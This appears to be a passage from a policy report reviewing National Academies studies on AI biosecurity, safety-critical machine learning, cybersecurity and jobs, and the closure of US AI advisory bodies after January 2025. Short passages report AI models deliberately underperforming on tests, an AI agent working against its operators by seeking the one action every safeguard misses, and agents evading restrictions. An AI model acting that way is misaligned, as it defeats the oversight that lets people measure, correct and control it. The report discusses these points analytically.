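This process gives a report unusual authority. An official who cites it doesn't have to defend the choice of experts, and opponents can't easily dismiss it as the work of a company or a political party. The process handles uncertainty less well. Reviewers check that the evidence supports each statement, and the National Academies now refuse work for which the "evidence base is insufficient". These rules suit settled science, but in a field that changes every few months they favor research already published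 when the committee was writing.

The checks on conflicts of interest have also failed at times. In 2017 the Academies decided to print members' conflicts in reports as well as online, according to The Scientist's *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy*. The watchdog group POGO (2021) later examined a $1.2 million study of alleged overcharging by drug makers. Two of the study committee's 14 members had disclosed conflicts, and POGO found that another seven had undisclosed ties.

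The main drawback is how long the process takes. Biden signed his order on 30 October 2023 and gave the Defense Department 120 days to sign a contract. Officials briefed the committee on 21 June 2024, the committee held public meetings from August to October, and the Academies announced the report on 14 March 2025 in *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025). The process took more than 16 months from order to publication, although the committee itself needed only about nine.

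### A narrower question than Biden's

In Executive Order 14110, the White House asked for an assessment of how AI could increase biological risks, "including risks from generative AI models trained on biological data". It also asked for advice on the government's data about pathogens, on how AI could reduce the risks, and on anything else about AI and synthetic biology that the Secretary of Defense thought relevant.

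The statement of task directed the committee to focus on AI tools trained on biological data, and on threats that could spread from person to person and cause an epidemic or pandemic. The committee chose to consider smaller threats as well. It included language models trained specifically on biology but excluded general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, except as a possible future means of operating biological tools.

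The Defense Department, the Army Research Office and the National Academy of Sciences paid for the study, and the members thanked the Defense Department for its guidance on the scope. The members had a reason to leave chatbots out, since Biden's order separately required the Department of Homeland Security to evaluate how AI models could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

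The co-chairs were Michael Imperiale, a University of Michigan virologist who had led the Academies' 2018 study of synthetic biology and biodefense, and Lynda Stuart, who ran the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington. Seven of the 12 members (58%) were academics, compared with a third on NSCAI and 30% on NAIAC. The seven include Heidi Howard, who taught at University College Cork but also worked for Google DeepMind; if DeepMind was her main job, the count would fall to six. Counting Kjiersten Fagnan, who worked at an Energy Department genome institute within a university-managed laboratory, as an academic would raise the seven to eight. The other four non-academics came from Microsoft, two biotechnology companies and a contractor that helps run a federal high-containment laboratory.

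The members' biographies in the National Academies report list several other ties to AI companies. One academic consulted for Microsoft, and another had briefly taken part in research for OpenAI. Howard led Google DeepMind's tests of whether language models could help with biological and other weapons, so the committee had an expert on the biological dangers of chatbots, though its instructions largely excluded that subject.

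It also heard from 21 outside experts. They included David Baker and John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on proteins; Horvitz, the Microsoft scientist on Biden's PCAST; and Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction. Brian Hie of Stanford University and the non-profit Arc Institute wrote the technical appendix on AI models.

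### From a design to a physical agent

Biological engineers design a molecule or organism, build it, test whether it behaves as expected, and learn from the results before trying again. The committee used this loop, described in the second chapter of the National Academies report, to work out which steps AI makes easier. It called the difference AI makes "capability uplift" and tried to separate it from what a skilled person could already do without AI.

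AI helps mostly with design. In drug discovery, for example, it can propose thousands of candidate molecules in days, which would probably take researchers years. Chemists still have to make and test the promising ones, as they do with new materials, and that takes equipment, supplies and skill.

An attacker would face the same problem, because a dangerous design on a computer harms nobody until someone produces the agent. To use it as a weapon, they must also make enough of the agent and deliver it. The committee therefore judged each threat partly by how much work remained after the design was finished.

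This method suits the evidence the committee had, which included no classified information. The committee did not estimate how likely an attack was, which would have required knowing who might want to carry one out. For such estimates, it pointed to an earlier committee's 2018 framework, which covers how easy a technology is to use, how well the product would work as a weapon, what an attacker would need, and how well defenders could respond.

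### Toxins, modified pathogens and new viruses

The committee examined three threats in order of biological complexity. These were the National Academies' findings on the tools of late 2024:

| Threat | What AI biological tools could do | Why it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Toxins | Design new ones and redesign known ones | Harm would probably be local, because a toxin does not spread |
| Existing pathogens made more dangerous | Perhaps model a few specific features related to virulence | Poor data and complex biology made predictions unreliable |
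| Wholly new viruses | Nothing yet | This would be the largest increase in pandemic risk if it became possible |

The most worrying finding about present risks concerned toxins. The committee wrote that redesigned toxins might get past the screening that DNA suppliers use. Horvitz and a colleague had already found this in work that was unpublished at the time. But an attacker would still have to make the toxin and check that it worked.

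A pathogen is much harder to design than a toxin because it must enter a host's cells, copy itself, survive the immune system and reach another host. Each ability can depend on several genes and on the host, and a change that improves one ability may damage another. The National Academies committee concluded in the third chapter of its report that AI tools could not yet be used to design and build a new agent capable of causing an epidemic.

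It also made a weaker argument from chaos theory. Small changes in a virus can have large and unpredictable effects as it evolves, so even excellent AI might be unable to forecast the results of a design. This is an obstacle for anyone who wants precise control, but less of one for someone who doesn't care exactly what happens after a release.

### Why data was the bottleneck

The committee attributed these limits mainly to a shortage of data. AlphaFold, by contrast, learned from about 200,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over decades and stored in one public database in a standard format. Protein structure is also unusually well suited to machine learning, since researchers can measure it directly and match it to the protein's sequence.

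Nothing similar existed for the traits that make a virus dangerous. During the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists collected more than 15 million genome sequences of the virus but had laboratory measurements of its behavior for only a small fraction of them. A model trained on sequences alone can learn what viral genomes look like without learning which ones spread easily. Existing measurements also contain errors, and laboratories record them in different ways.

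The committee tested this reasoning against gene therapy, where researchers adapt harmless viruses to carry treatments into cells. These researchers have comparatively good data and strong incentives to succeed, but they still need AI to generate many candidates and rounds of laboratory testing to find a few that work. An attacker with poor data probably couldn't skip the testing either.

Officials who watch for new datasets might also see a dangerous capability coming before anyone has built it. A company can train a new model privately, but large collections of biological measurements take years to assemble, often with public money.

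### The recommendations

The committee made seven recommendations, addressed mostly to named agencies:

| Subject | Recommendation | Main recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Keep funding research on infectious agents and build disease surveillance networks | Five departments, including Defense and Health |
| Countermeasures | Fund AI design of vaccines, drugs and other defenses | Health and Defense |
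| Countermeasures | Prepare a partnership with companies that can supply AI tools and computing in an emergency | Health, Energy and Defense |
| Evaluation | Develop an "if-then" strategy for tracking data and AI capabilities | Defense and the AI Safety Institute |
| Data | Pay for public datasets that AI can use, and for advanced biological AI models | Research funding agencies |
| Data | Treat federal biological databases as strategic assets, check where data come from and keep quality high | Agencies that hold or fund them |
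| Data | Explore central stores of data for training AI | The NAIRR pilot |

The if-then strategy, the most original of these, would have officials agree in advance on which developments should prompt a closer look. For example, if researchers establish clear links between viral sequences and virulence, the government should test whether AI models can predict or design virulence. The report's fourth chapter also proposes that if a model can "predictably generate" a new virus that replicates, the government should assess the risk of its use in weapons. A University of Virginia post, *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), praised the strategy as a practical alternative to blanket restrictions based on hypothetical risks.

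The strategy avoids having to predict the future, but the committee left the hardest parts to others. It did not define "predictably" or set a deadline, and it mostly called for another assessment once something had happened, so an agency could follow the advice fully without ever restricting anything.

The committee's advice on data is also in tension with its finding that data was the bottleneck. Measurements that would help researchers develop vaccines could also help someone design a worse pathogen, and the committee wanted far more of them published in a form suited to AI. It suggested that weighing risks and benefits "may be useful", a mild answer to Biden's request for ways to reduce the risks of the government's own pathogen data. In February 2026 a group of biosecurity researchers proposed in *Science* that most biological data stay open while governments restrict access to the small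 portion that would teach AI the most about dangerous traits. The committee could have recommended something similar.

The study called screening DNA orders an important but "imperfect control point", because some buyers could avoid commercial suppliers and existing software might miss new designs. It formally concluded only that screening needs more research.

The committee was wary of restricting the AI tools themselves. It learned that mpox vaccine researchers had been unable to use AlphaFold 3 for several weeks because the developers had blocked work on certain viruses. The researchers eventually got access, but the example shows that a crude safeguard can delay useful research.

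The study shows the highest level of engagement with biological misuse because it analyzes the danger in detail and recommends action. It does not cover escalation of war or loss of control, which were not part of its task.

### The first AI-designed viral genomes

The report's finding on new viruses became outdated soonest. In September 2025, six months after the report was published, a team from the Arc Institute and Stanford announced that AI had designed complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. The senior researcher was Brian Hie, who had written the committee's appendix. His team used AI models to generate variations on a small, well-studied virus, made about 300 of the designs, and found that 16 produced working viruses. Some of these outcompeted the natural virus in the laboratory.

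The committee had written that no available tool could design a virus, and it made no exception for simple ones. Some of the team's designs differed enough from any known virus to count as new species, which few readers in March 2025 would have expected so soon. A defender of the committee's statement could argue that the designs were not wholly new, because the models had trained on related viruses and the team used a natural virus as a template.

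The reasoning behind the finding held up better. The team worked with one of the simplest and best-understood families of viruses, for which there were thousands of related genomes, and about 95% of its designs failed, so testing was still essential. The models' developers had also excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the original training data, partly for safety. The experiment doesn't show that AI could design a virus that spreads between people, which remains a much harder problem with much worse data.

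The success rate of about 5% shows how vague the if-then strategy is, because it might or might not count as "predictably" generating a virus that can replicate. Neither the Defense Department nor the AI Safety Institute's successor appears to have announced an assessment in response.

Later research has supported the committee's conclusion on toxins. Horvitz and his colleagues reported in October 2025 that even improved screening software would miss some redesigned toxins. No public demonstration has clearly contradicted the committee's conclusion on modified pathogens. The non-profit NTI, which works on nuclear and biological threats, described progress in AI biological tools as "steady, incremental" in its spring 2026 survey.

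### What the study missed by leaving out chatbots

The committee wrote that AI biological models do not affect the bottleneck in physical production. That was accurate, but largely because the study excluded chatbots, the kind of AI most likely to help with the steps the committee considered hardest. A chatbot can suggest possible reasons why a novice's experiment failed, which a model that predicts protein structures can't do.

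The committee discussed language models briefly and was unimpressed. It criticized an earlier experiment in which students questioned chatbots about pathogens, because the students' detailed prompts may have contained the information they were looking for. It also wrote that current language models "cannot reason well", while noting that this was changing. That judgment was out of date by the time the report appeared, because it relied on research from before the first "reasoning" models, which OpenAI released in September 2024 while the committee was still meeting.

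More evidence on chatbots soon followed. In April 2025 the non-profit SecureBio and its partners published a test of practical virology problems. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%, while expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialties. In May, Anthropic added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. OpenAI took a comparable precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July. Neither company claimed to have proved that its model could do this.

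Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of the RAND Corporation went further that year, arguing that models available in 2024 could already guide people through laboratory work that experts had assumed required hands-on experience. McKelvey had helped review the Academies' draft, so the committee probably had access to this line of criticism. Reviewers do not endorse a report, and the Academies keep their comments confidential.

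The best experimental evidence supports the committee more than its critics. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to use either chatbots and the internet or the internet alone for harmless laboratory tasks that resemble parts of work with viruses. About 5% of those with chatbots completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about 7% of those without. The chatbot group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but the differences were too small to rule out chance. A good score on written questions does not translate directly into laboratory skill. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and so few people finished in either group that it could have missed a moderate effect. It also did not measure how much AI helps trained biologists.

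Chatbots and biological tools have also become harder to distinguish. NTI found that AI coding agents had made computational biology more accessible, so someone can ask a general-purpose model to run specialized software for them. Automated laboratories have advanced too. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had designed 36,000 experiments for an automated laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks, where one of the committee's members was chief scientific officer, and had cut the cost of a standard way of making proteins by 40%. People still had to prepare and load materials. The committee had listed both developments as things to watch, though it could not study them.

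Most safeguards are on chatbots, not on the tools the committee examined. The research group Epoch AI reported in January 2025 that only about 3% of 375 biological AI models had any safeguards. Many of the models are free to download, so their developers could not withdraw them if they later proved dangerous.

By late 2026 experts still disagreed about how much had changed. The Nobel-winning biochemist Jennifer Doudna said in a June interview that innovation in biology was "still really in the domain of human beings", a remark the Congressional Research Service quoted in a briefing for Congress. Bill Gates warned in September that AI had crossed a threshold in its ability to help with biological attacks. In October, Panjabi (2026) agreed with Gates in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official* that AI had crossed a line in design, but wrote that an attacker still needs DNA,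 equipment and a laboratory, and that AI had "not yet dissolved those barriers".

The division between design and production is therefore still useful. The study's narrow scope made it less useful to officials, who mostly had to decide what to do about general-purpose models, but did not make its central finding wrong.

### What the government did with it

The government did not have to reply to the study, because the one-year deadline for answering presidential advisory committees does not cover the Academies. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The institute was one of the two bodies that the study's committee wanted to run the if-then strategy, and it kept biosecurity among its priorities after the change.

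Policy since then has often pointed in the same direction as the study:

- In May 2025 Trump ordered OSTP to revise or replace the government's framework for DNA screening within 90 days. The deadline passed without a new framework.
- Besides mandatory screening, his AI Action Plan called for a way for DNA suppliers to share information about suspicious customers.
- The Genesis Mission's plan to train AI on federal scientific data fits the committee's advice on data.

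None of this is good evidence of influence. The Action Plan went further on screening than the committee, which had asked only for research. Biden's officials had also written the first framework before the committee's first public meeting. Others wanted better biological data too, including the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a temporary body created by Congress. In April 2025, the commission called for a large national network of biological data. One of its members, Alexander Titus, had also served on the Academies' committee.

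The if-then strategy would be a better test, because the idea was distinctive and the committee named the agencies responsible. Panjabi's article suggests that the government had not adopted it by October 2026. He complained that nothing followed when AI crossed the threshold Gates described, since "no one had decided in advance" what to do. He proposed his own triggers, each with a matching action. The committee's triggers mostly concern datasets and models, while Panjabi's concern people and laboratories. One of his triggers is proof that someone without advanced training used AI to solve an experimental problem that used to require an expert. A government could use both lists, since the committee's gives earlier warning and Panjabi's gives stronger evidence of danger.

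Anthropic had by then disclosed five cases of biological misuse of its models, one of which involved a researcher studying how H5N1 bird flu adapts to mammals. The company banned the accounts. The public account does not establish that the researcher meant harm, and someone trying to prevent a pandemic could ask the same question. The committee had this difficulty in mind when it warned against confusing capability with intent.

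Federal action in 2026 relied mostly on voluntary measures. In June, an executive order asked agencies to develop a voluntary framework for companies to disclose their models to the government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. On 6 October, Trump and the leaders of several large AI companies signed an accord for the companies to strengthen their internal controls on biological and other risks. Panjabi objected that the accord left the companies largely free to choose the safeguards and decide when a risk was serious enough to act on. A bipartisan Senate bill to expand DNA screening had not advanced since January. Biosecurity is also part of the AI risk report requested from Trump's science council.

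The Academies still present the study as part of their current work on AI safety, most recently in *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety* (Kearney, 2026). Under their rules, they don't revise a published report when the science changes, so correcting the sentence about new viruses would take a new study.

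## The National Academies on safety engineering, cybersecurity and jobs

Three other National Academies publications deal with machines that can injure people, attacks on computer networks, and jobs. Congress asked for the one about jobs. Private donors paid for the other two, so no federal agency had ordered them.

### A safety study with an unusual sponsor

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) is a consensus study, like the one on biology. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much of the research on extreme risks from AI, sponsored it. Good Ventures, a partner foundation, lists a $309,441 grant for the study under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence".

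The statement of task concerned the trustworthiness of machine learning, "especially very large or complex models", in systems whose failure could hurt someone. It allowed the committee to make findings but not recommendations.

George Pappas, an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania, chaired the committee. Eight of the ten members who finished the study were academics (80%, compared with 58% on the biology committee). The other two came from IBM and Microsoft. Ashley Llorens, the Microsoft member, also served on NAIAC.

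### Why learned systems fit safety engineering poorly

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure people or damage property or the environment, such as an aircraft's flight controls or a hospital ventilator. Engineers measure risk by how often a harm occurs and how severe it is. They list every harm the system could cause, then add safeguards until the risk falls below a level society tolerates. They also write requirements for each component and test whether the component meets them. These methods can make systems very safe. The National Academies committee noted that at the 2022 accident rate, someone could take one commercial jet flight a day for about 25,000 years before being in a fatal accident.

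This method depends on knowing what each component should do and how often it will fail. Machine learning makes both hard to determine. To build a system that recognizes pedestrians, engineers supply labeled pictures instead of writing rules, and training adjusts millions or billions of numbers in the model to reduce its errors. The pictures are in effect the specification, and they are always incomplete because nobody can photograph every street in every kind of weather.

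In its third chapter, the National Academies committee described several problems that follow:

- **Rare cases.** Training usually minimizes the average error, so a model can do well overall while failing in unusual situations, which may be the dangerous ones.
- **Shortcuts.** One system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear.
- **Novelty.** A model learns only the features it needs for its training task, so it may not register what makes an unfamiliar object different. Engineers can test it on objects they held back from training, but before deployment they can't check whether future surprises will resemble those objects.
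- **Attacks.** Tiny changes to a picture can cause large mistakes. In one example, changes invisible to people made a model label a school bus an ostrich.

The best image classifier the committee cited was right 97% of the time on a standard test, while a common requirement for safety-critical systems is no more than one error in a billion. To meet that requirement, safeguards would have to catch all but one in 30 million of the classifier's mistakes.

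Redundancy makes a system safer, but it helps less when components fail for the same reasons. If a car had six independent detectors that each missed 3% of pedestrians, all six would miss the same person less than once in a billion times. Real detectors are not independent, since fog that blinds one camera will blind the others, so engineers add different kinds of sensors, such as radar. Engineers also can't rely on testing to prove such a low error rate, because showing with 95% confidence that a component errs less than once in a billion uses would take about 3 billion trials in a row without an error.

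The committee's comparison is rough because many mistakes on that image test are confusions between similar categories, such as breeds of dog, and because a car captures many successive images of a pedestrian. A fairer comparison would narrow the gap but probably not close it.

The committee proposed designing the whole system on the assumption that its learned parts will make mistakes. For example, a car that can't identify an object ahead should slow down, take more pictures and give the object plenty of room. Thomas Dietterich, a committee member and computer scientist at Oregon State University, told Frueh (2025), in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, that machine learning researchers have generally focused on average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case.

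### The research agenda

The National Academies committee identified ten gaps in research, which fall into six groups:

| Subject | What the committee wanted |
|---|---|
| Data | Tools for specifying and collecting the data a component needs; public test sets that show how severe the harm could be in each scenario |
| Training | Algorithms that remain reliable when conditions change |
| Shortcuts | Practical ways to prevent or detect reliance on accidental patterns; methods of explaining a model's output that take less labor |
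| Uncertainty | General ways to express and calibrate uncertainty about complex predictions, such as the paths of everyone near a car |
| Verification | Methods of proving that a network has certain properties that work on large networks |
| Evaluation | Tests of whole systems throughout their lives; measures suited to particular tasks and conditions |

Machine learning researchers and safety engineers rarely work together, and the committee thought the agenda would need a new engineering discipline that draws on both fields.

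The committee could not make formal recommendations, but its National Academies chapter on regulation came close to one. Members believed that manufacturers should show that a system is safe enough before it is widely used, instead of leaving officials to investigate after an accident. They also wanted advance reviews like those for medical experiments on people. American aviation regulators already get involved early in a system's development, while car safety regulators usually get involved near the end. The committee discussed showing safety in advance only for safety-critical systems, but applying the principle to frontier models would resemble the licensing that the Center for AI Policy had urged on NAIAC.

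### General-purpose models and loss of control

Although the study's task emphasized very large models, the committee concentrated on physical systems such as cars, medical robots and the power grid rather than chatbots, and discussed general-purpose models only briefly. In the study's National Academies summary, the committee judged that foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many uses, fell short of safety standards. These models can invent facts and tell users what they want to hear, and engineers had found it virtually impossible to trace an output to its cause.

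The committee also said that the best methods for mathematically verifying neural networks worked on small networks and simple image datasets, but that engineers could not scale them up to give meaningful guarantees for foundation models. It suggested a "trust but verify" approach to foundation models, while acknowledging that nobody knew how to verify them.

The study does not cover loss of control or name it among the concerns it excludes. In a note on scope, the committee set aside the broader field of "AI safety", which it associated with privacy, security, fairness, inequality and ethics, though it said these concerns might still deserve urgent attention. The chapter on regulation mentions "existential risks" once in passing, as something that draws public attention.

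Some of the research, such as work on detecting novel situations and limiting the damage from errors, would still help with AI agents that browse the web and run software. These agents also meet situations their developers never tested, and they too may have learned a shortcut instead of the intended goal.

But the standard reasoning about safeguards assumes that components fail by accident, as a faulty camera does, and not by trying to fool the components that check them. An AI agent working against its operators might look for the one action that every safeguard would miss, and multiplying the safeguards' failure rates would then underestimate the risk. Security engineers do plan for intelligent opponents, but the committee also left security outside its scope.

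### A faster kind of report

The Academies instead covered AI and hacking in a rapid expert consultation, a short publication in which a few specialists address a narrow question. The views in it belong to its authors, not to the National Academies. Outside experts review the draft, but it cannot include policy recommendations. The task for this consultation, printed in the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), also ruled out formal findings and conclusions.

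The three authors were Nadya Bliss, who runs a national security institute at Arizona State University; Giovanni Vigna, who directs an institute on AI and cyber threats at the University of California, Santa Barbara; and Paul England, an independent consultant and former Microsoft engineer. A family fund that supports the Academies' rapid-response work paid for the project. The five reviewers included Phil Venables, the security executive who had served on the generative AI working group of Biden's science council.

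The format's main advantage is speed. The consultation came out on 24 June 2026 and cites a newspaper article from 2 June, whereas the slower biology study was already out of date on language models when it appeared. But three people cannot represent the range of opinion on a larger committee, and their views carry less weight than the Academies' own.

### Why attackers may gain first

An attacker needs to find only one way into a network, while defenders must protect all of it at all times. Bliss, England and Vigna (2026) argue in *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* that AI will worsen this imbalance in the near term, because attackers' work is easier to speed up. AI can help attackers study a target, find a flaw, write code to exploit it and compose messages that trick employees. As evidence, the paper cites a security company's report on a single operator who used two AI platforms against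 nine government agencies. In *AI is a cybersecurity problem — and also a solution* (2026), Bliss told ASU News that a sophisticated attack used to require a sophisticated attacker.

Defenders have to coordinate across teams and avoid breaking the systems they protect. If an AI model finds a flaw in a hospital's records software, a criminal could exploit it the same day. The hospital has to wait for the supplier's fix, check that it doesn't interfere with other equipment, and find a time when doctors can manage without the system.

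Officials also lack good information about how quickly the danger is growing, because there is no widely accepted way to measure how well AI systems attack or defend. One cited paper found that language models can deliberately underperform on tests, which would make measurement even harder.

According to the paper, restrictions would delay the problem but not solve it. Governments and companies could limit access to the best models, control exports of AI chips, or make it harder to copy a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs. But these abilities would still spread, partly through models that anyone can download.

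### How defenders could catch up

The more hopeful part of the argument is that defenders have a full view of their own systems, which attackers usually lack. Many organizations now check their security periodically and fix the flaws they find. With AI, they could do this continuously while also watching for intruders, using a shared and constantly updated picture of the network. An attacker with an equally good model would have less information about the network. AI could also help programmers write safer software, and engineers could test defenses on detailed simulations of critical systems.

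The National Academies authors called the short-term outlook "concerning" and the longer-term one "cautiously optimistic". The short-term forecast is better supported because it follows from existing differences between attack and defense, while the longer-term one depends on large investments that organizations have yet to make. The authors' own historical example gives some reason to doubt the longer-term forecast. When companies rushed onto the internet in the late 1990s, they neglected security, and practices improved only after major break-ins. Bliss said in the news release by Galvin (2026), *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, that security would keep getting less attention than new capabilities unless incentives changed. The authors suggested that stronger financial disclosure requirements and new rules for critical industries could change those incentives.

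Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* warns that AI is speeding up the discovery of flaws while efforts to fix them lag behind, and calls for action within months. If fixes keep lagging, defenders could learn of far more weaknesses without becoming much safer.

### The December 2026 test

The near-term forecast soon looked right about capabilities. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated network for practicing attacks. The two OpenAI models compromised this one without human help in every run they completed. The institute had hardened the network and not deliberately planted a way in, so the models had to do original security research.

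The median cost of a run with GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, which fits the argument that attacks now require less money and expertise. Progress was also fast. No model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended test network until April, and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on the harder one.

But the conditions favored the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The test therefore shows what the models can do against fixed defenses, but very little about the balance between attack and defense. The hopeful forecast concerns networks where people and AI systems respond to an intruder in real time, so testing it would require capable AI on both sides.

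Breaking into one company is not a catastrophe, but using the same skills to shut down a country's power supply could be. A National Academies publication analyzing this kind of misuse warns that without AI-enabled defenses, critical infrastructure would face autonomous attacks on a scale that people could not handle. Its format forbids formal recommendations, but it ends by calling action "the only viable path".

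### Jobs

The National Academies published *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, a consensus study, in 2025, after releasing an early version in November 2024. Congress had requested the study in the same defense act that created NAIAC. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, and Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, were the co-chairs.

The committee expected AI to raise productivity substantially but could not say how the gains would be shared. AI might make a worker's expertise more valuable by helping her do more with it, or less valuable by letting others do the same work without training. Brynjolfsson had studied the second effect at a company whose customer service agents used an AI assistant. Their productivity rose by about 14% on average, and by about a third among the newest and least skilled. The committee also wanted better data on how employers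 use AI and more training for workers throughout their careers.

The members expected further technical progress but were unsure how fast it would come, and they advised policymakers to prepare for a wide range of outcomes. This was sensible, but it makes the forecast hard to check. Most of the evidence they had concerned assistants that help a person with a short task. In November 2026 the research group METR reported that public AI models could complete some technical tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, succeeding about half the time. A system like that might do a new employee's whole assignment, and studies of assistants provide little evidence about what happens then.

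The effect on the whole economy has been less dramatic. US output per hour outside farming grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the previous two years. New technologies often take years to raise productivity, because businesses first have to reorganize around them.

### No full study of loss of control

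The Academies do not appear to have made a full study of loss of control, or of extreme AI risk as a whole. Kearney's September 2026 summary of their work on AI safety lists no such study. It covers the publications on jobs, biology and cybersecurity, and a 2024 group on the responsible use of AI in research. The summary is incomplete, since it omits the study of safety-critical systems, but it would probably have included a major report on extreme risk.

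One obstacle may be the Academies' rule against taking on questions with too little evidence. That rule was a stronger reason not to do the study in 2023 than it is now, because companies and government testers now regularly publish experiments and incident reports on AI agents that evade restrictions. Someone would also have to pay for the study, though Open Philanthropy's grant shows that the funder need not be a federal agency.

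The closest activity appears to be the National Academies' workshop *Securing AI Systems*. Its agenda includes a session on AI agents that act autonomously and use tools, with containment among the topics. A grant abstract, *EAGER*, describes what seems to be the same project, which is to produce an issue paper on threats to AI systems and risks from their use. The Academies do not endorse the opinions participants express at their workshops.

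## Advisory bodies closed, emptied or replaced since January 2025

NAIAC, Biden's science council and other expert bodies lost their members after Trump returned to office. His administration also closed, merged or reshaped others that dealt with AI directly or advised agencies that fund AI research. The method depended on how each body had been created.

| Date | Body | Change | Means |
|---|---|---|---|
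| 20 January 2025 | All Homeland Security advisory committees | Dismissal of members | Acting secretary's memo |
| 7 March 2025 | Homeland Security's AI board and seven other bodies | Abolition | Secretary's decision under a presidential order |
| June 2025 | AI Safety Institute | New name and emphasis | Commerce Secretary's decision |
| August 2025 | Six Energy Department science committees | Merger into one | Department's own authority |
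| 2025 | National Academies | Loss of federal work | Cancellation of contracts |
| April 2026 | National Science Board | Dismissal of members | Notice from the White House personnel office |
| May 2026 | AI Safety Institute Consortium | New name and focus | New agreements with members |
| September to November 2026 | The former AI Safety Institute | Another new name; closer White House supervision | Presidential order on terminology; informal request to staff |

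### The Homeland Security AI board

Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to create an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board. According to the department's April 2024 announcement, reprinted in SecurityInfoWatch's *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board tags public/private sectors* (2024), the board was to advise the secretary and the operators of power grids, pipelines and other critical infrastructure on how to use AI safely and prepare for AI-related disruptions to essential services. Preparing for disruptions was closely related to the problem of catastrophic misuse, since the worst such disruption would be an attack that shut down much of the country's power supply.

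Thirteen of the board's 22 members ran companies. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, Jensen Huang of NVIDIA, and the heads of an airline, an oil company and a weapons maker. Four members led non-profit groups and three were public officials. Only two (9%) were academics, compared with 30% on NAIAC. They were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, a non-profit research institute. The chief executives could put the board's advice into practice themselves, but they were also helping to write the standards for their own companies.

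The board produced one framework, which DHS published on 14 November 2024, nine days after Trump won the election (Akin Gump, *DHS Issues Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, 2024). Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure* describes it as a set of voluntary responsibilities for 16 sectors, divided among cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. The framework recommends action on misuse, such as developers testing their models for dangerous capabilities. It also recommends that developers align models with human values, which touches on loss of control but is too general to act on.

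The board lost its members on 20 January 2025, just over two months after the framework was released. That day, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, and acting secretary Benjamine Huffman ended all memberships on the Department of Homeland Security's advisory committees. In a memo quoted by Reuters, Huffman gave the reasons as "eliminating the misuse of resources" and putting national security first. The board formally existed until 7 March, when the new secretary, Kristi Noem, abolished it along with seven other bodies, according to the department's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025).

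Huffman could dismiss the members of every DHS committee, but Noem could abolish only the committees that no statute required. Gary Peters (2025), the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, sent Noem a list of 35 DHS committees and counted 20 that Congress had created. Noem closed eight bodies in March, none of which was among those 20.

Peters accepted that every president has a right to choose advisers, but objected that the department had dismissed people before it had replacements ready, which interrupted work that the law required. The clearest case was the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major hacks. It lost its outside members while investigating a Chinese breach of American telecommunications companies, as reported in Nextgov's *DHS cyber review board cleaned out in Trump move* (2025). New members could in principle have resumed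 that investigation, but they would first have had to learn what the old members knew.

*DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), a Columbia University blog post, predicted that the new committees would tell officials what Trump wanted to hear. Its author had served on or worked with two of the department's committees. Nobody can test the prediction for the AI board, because DHS never appointed a second group. The board planned to meet only four times a year, so cost is a weak explanation for closing it. The simpler explanation is that Trump had revoked the order behind it.

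### The order to cut committees

Noem acted under Executive Order 14217, which Trump signed on 19 February 2025. The order ended several committees by name, none of them concerned with AI, and gave three senior White House advisers 30 days to propose others to end. The General Services Administration told Government Executive (2025) that the policy was meant to reduce waste, fraud, abuse and inflation and to promote "American freedom and innovation".

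The Agriculture Department ended seven committees in May 2025 with its *Notice of Termination of Seven Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025). In June the Commerce Department closed several, including the Census Bureau's scientific advisory committee, according to The Census Project's *Trump Administration Officially Disbands Census Advisory Committees* (2025). NAIAC's statute protected it from being closed in the same way.

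Trump kept some committees that he had the power to end. In September 2025, he extended 21 presidential committees for two years, including his own science council, through an order published in the Federal Register. Seven of the others advise on national monuments, including some that Biden had set up.

### One committee for the Energy Department

The Energy Department's Office of Science is the largest federal sponsor of basic research in the physical sciences, and its supercomputers make it important to AI. It had six advisory committees for different fields, one of which covered scientific computing, including AI. The department officially ended all six on 8 August 2025, according to PRIA's *DOE Terminates Six Committees to Create One Science Advisory Superteam* (2025), and replaced them with a single Office of Science Advisory Committee.

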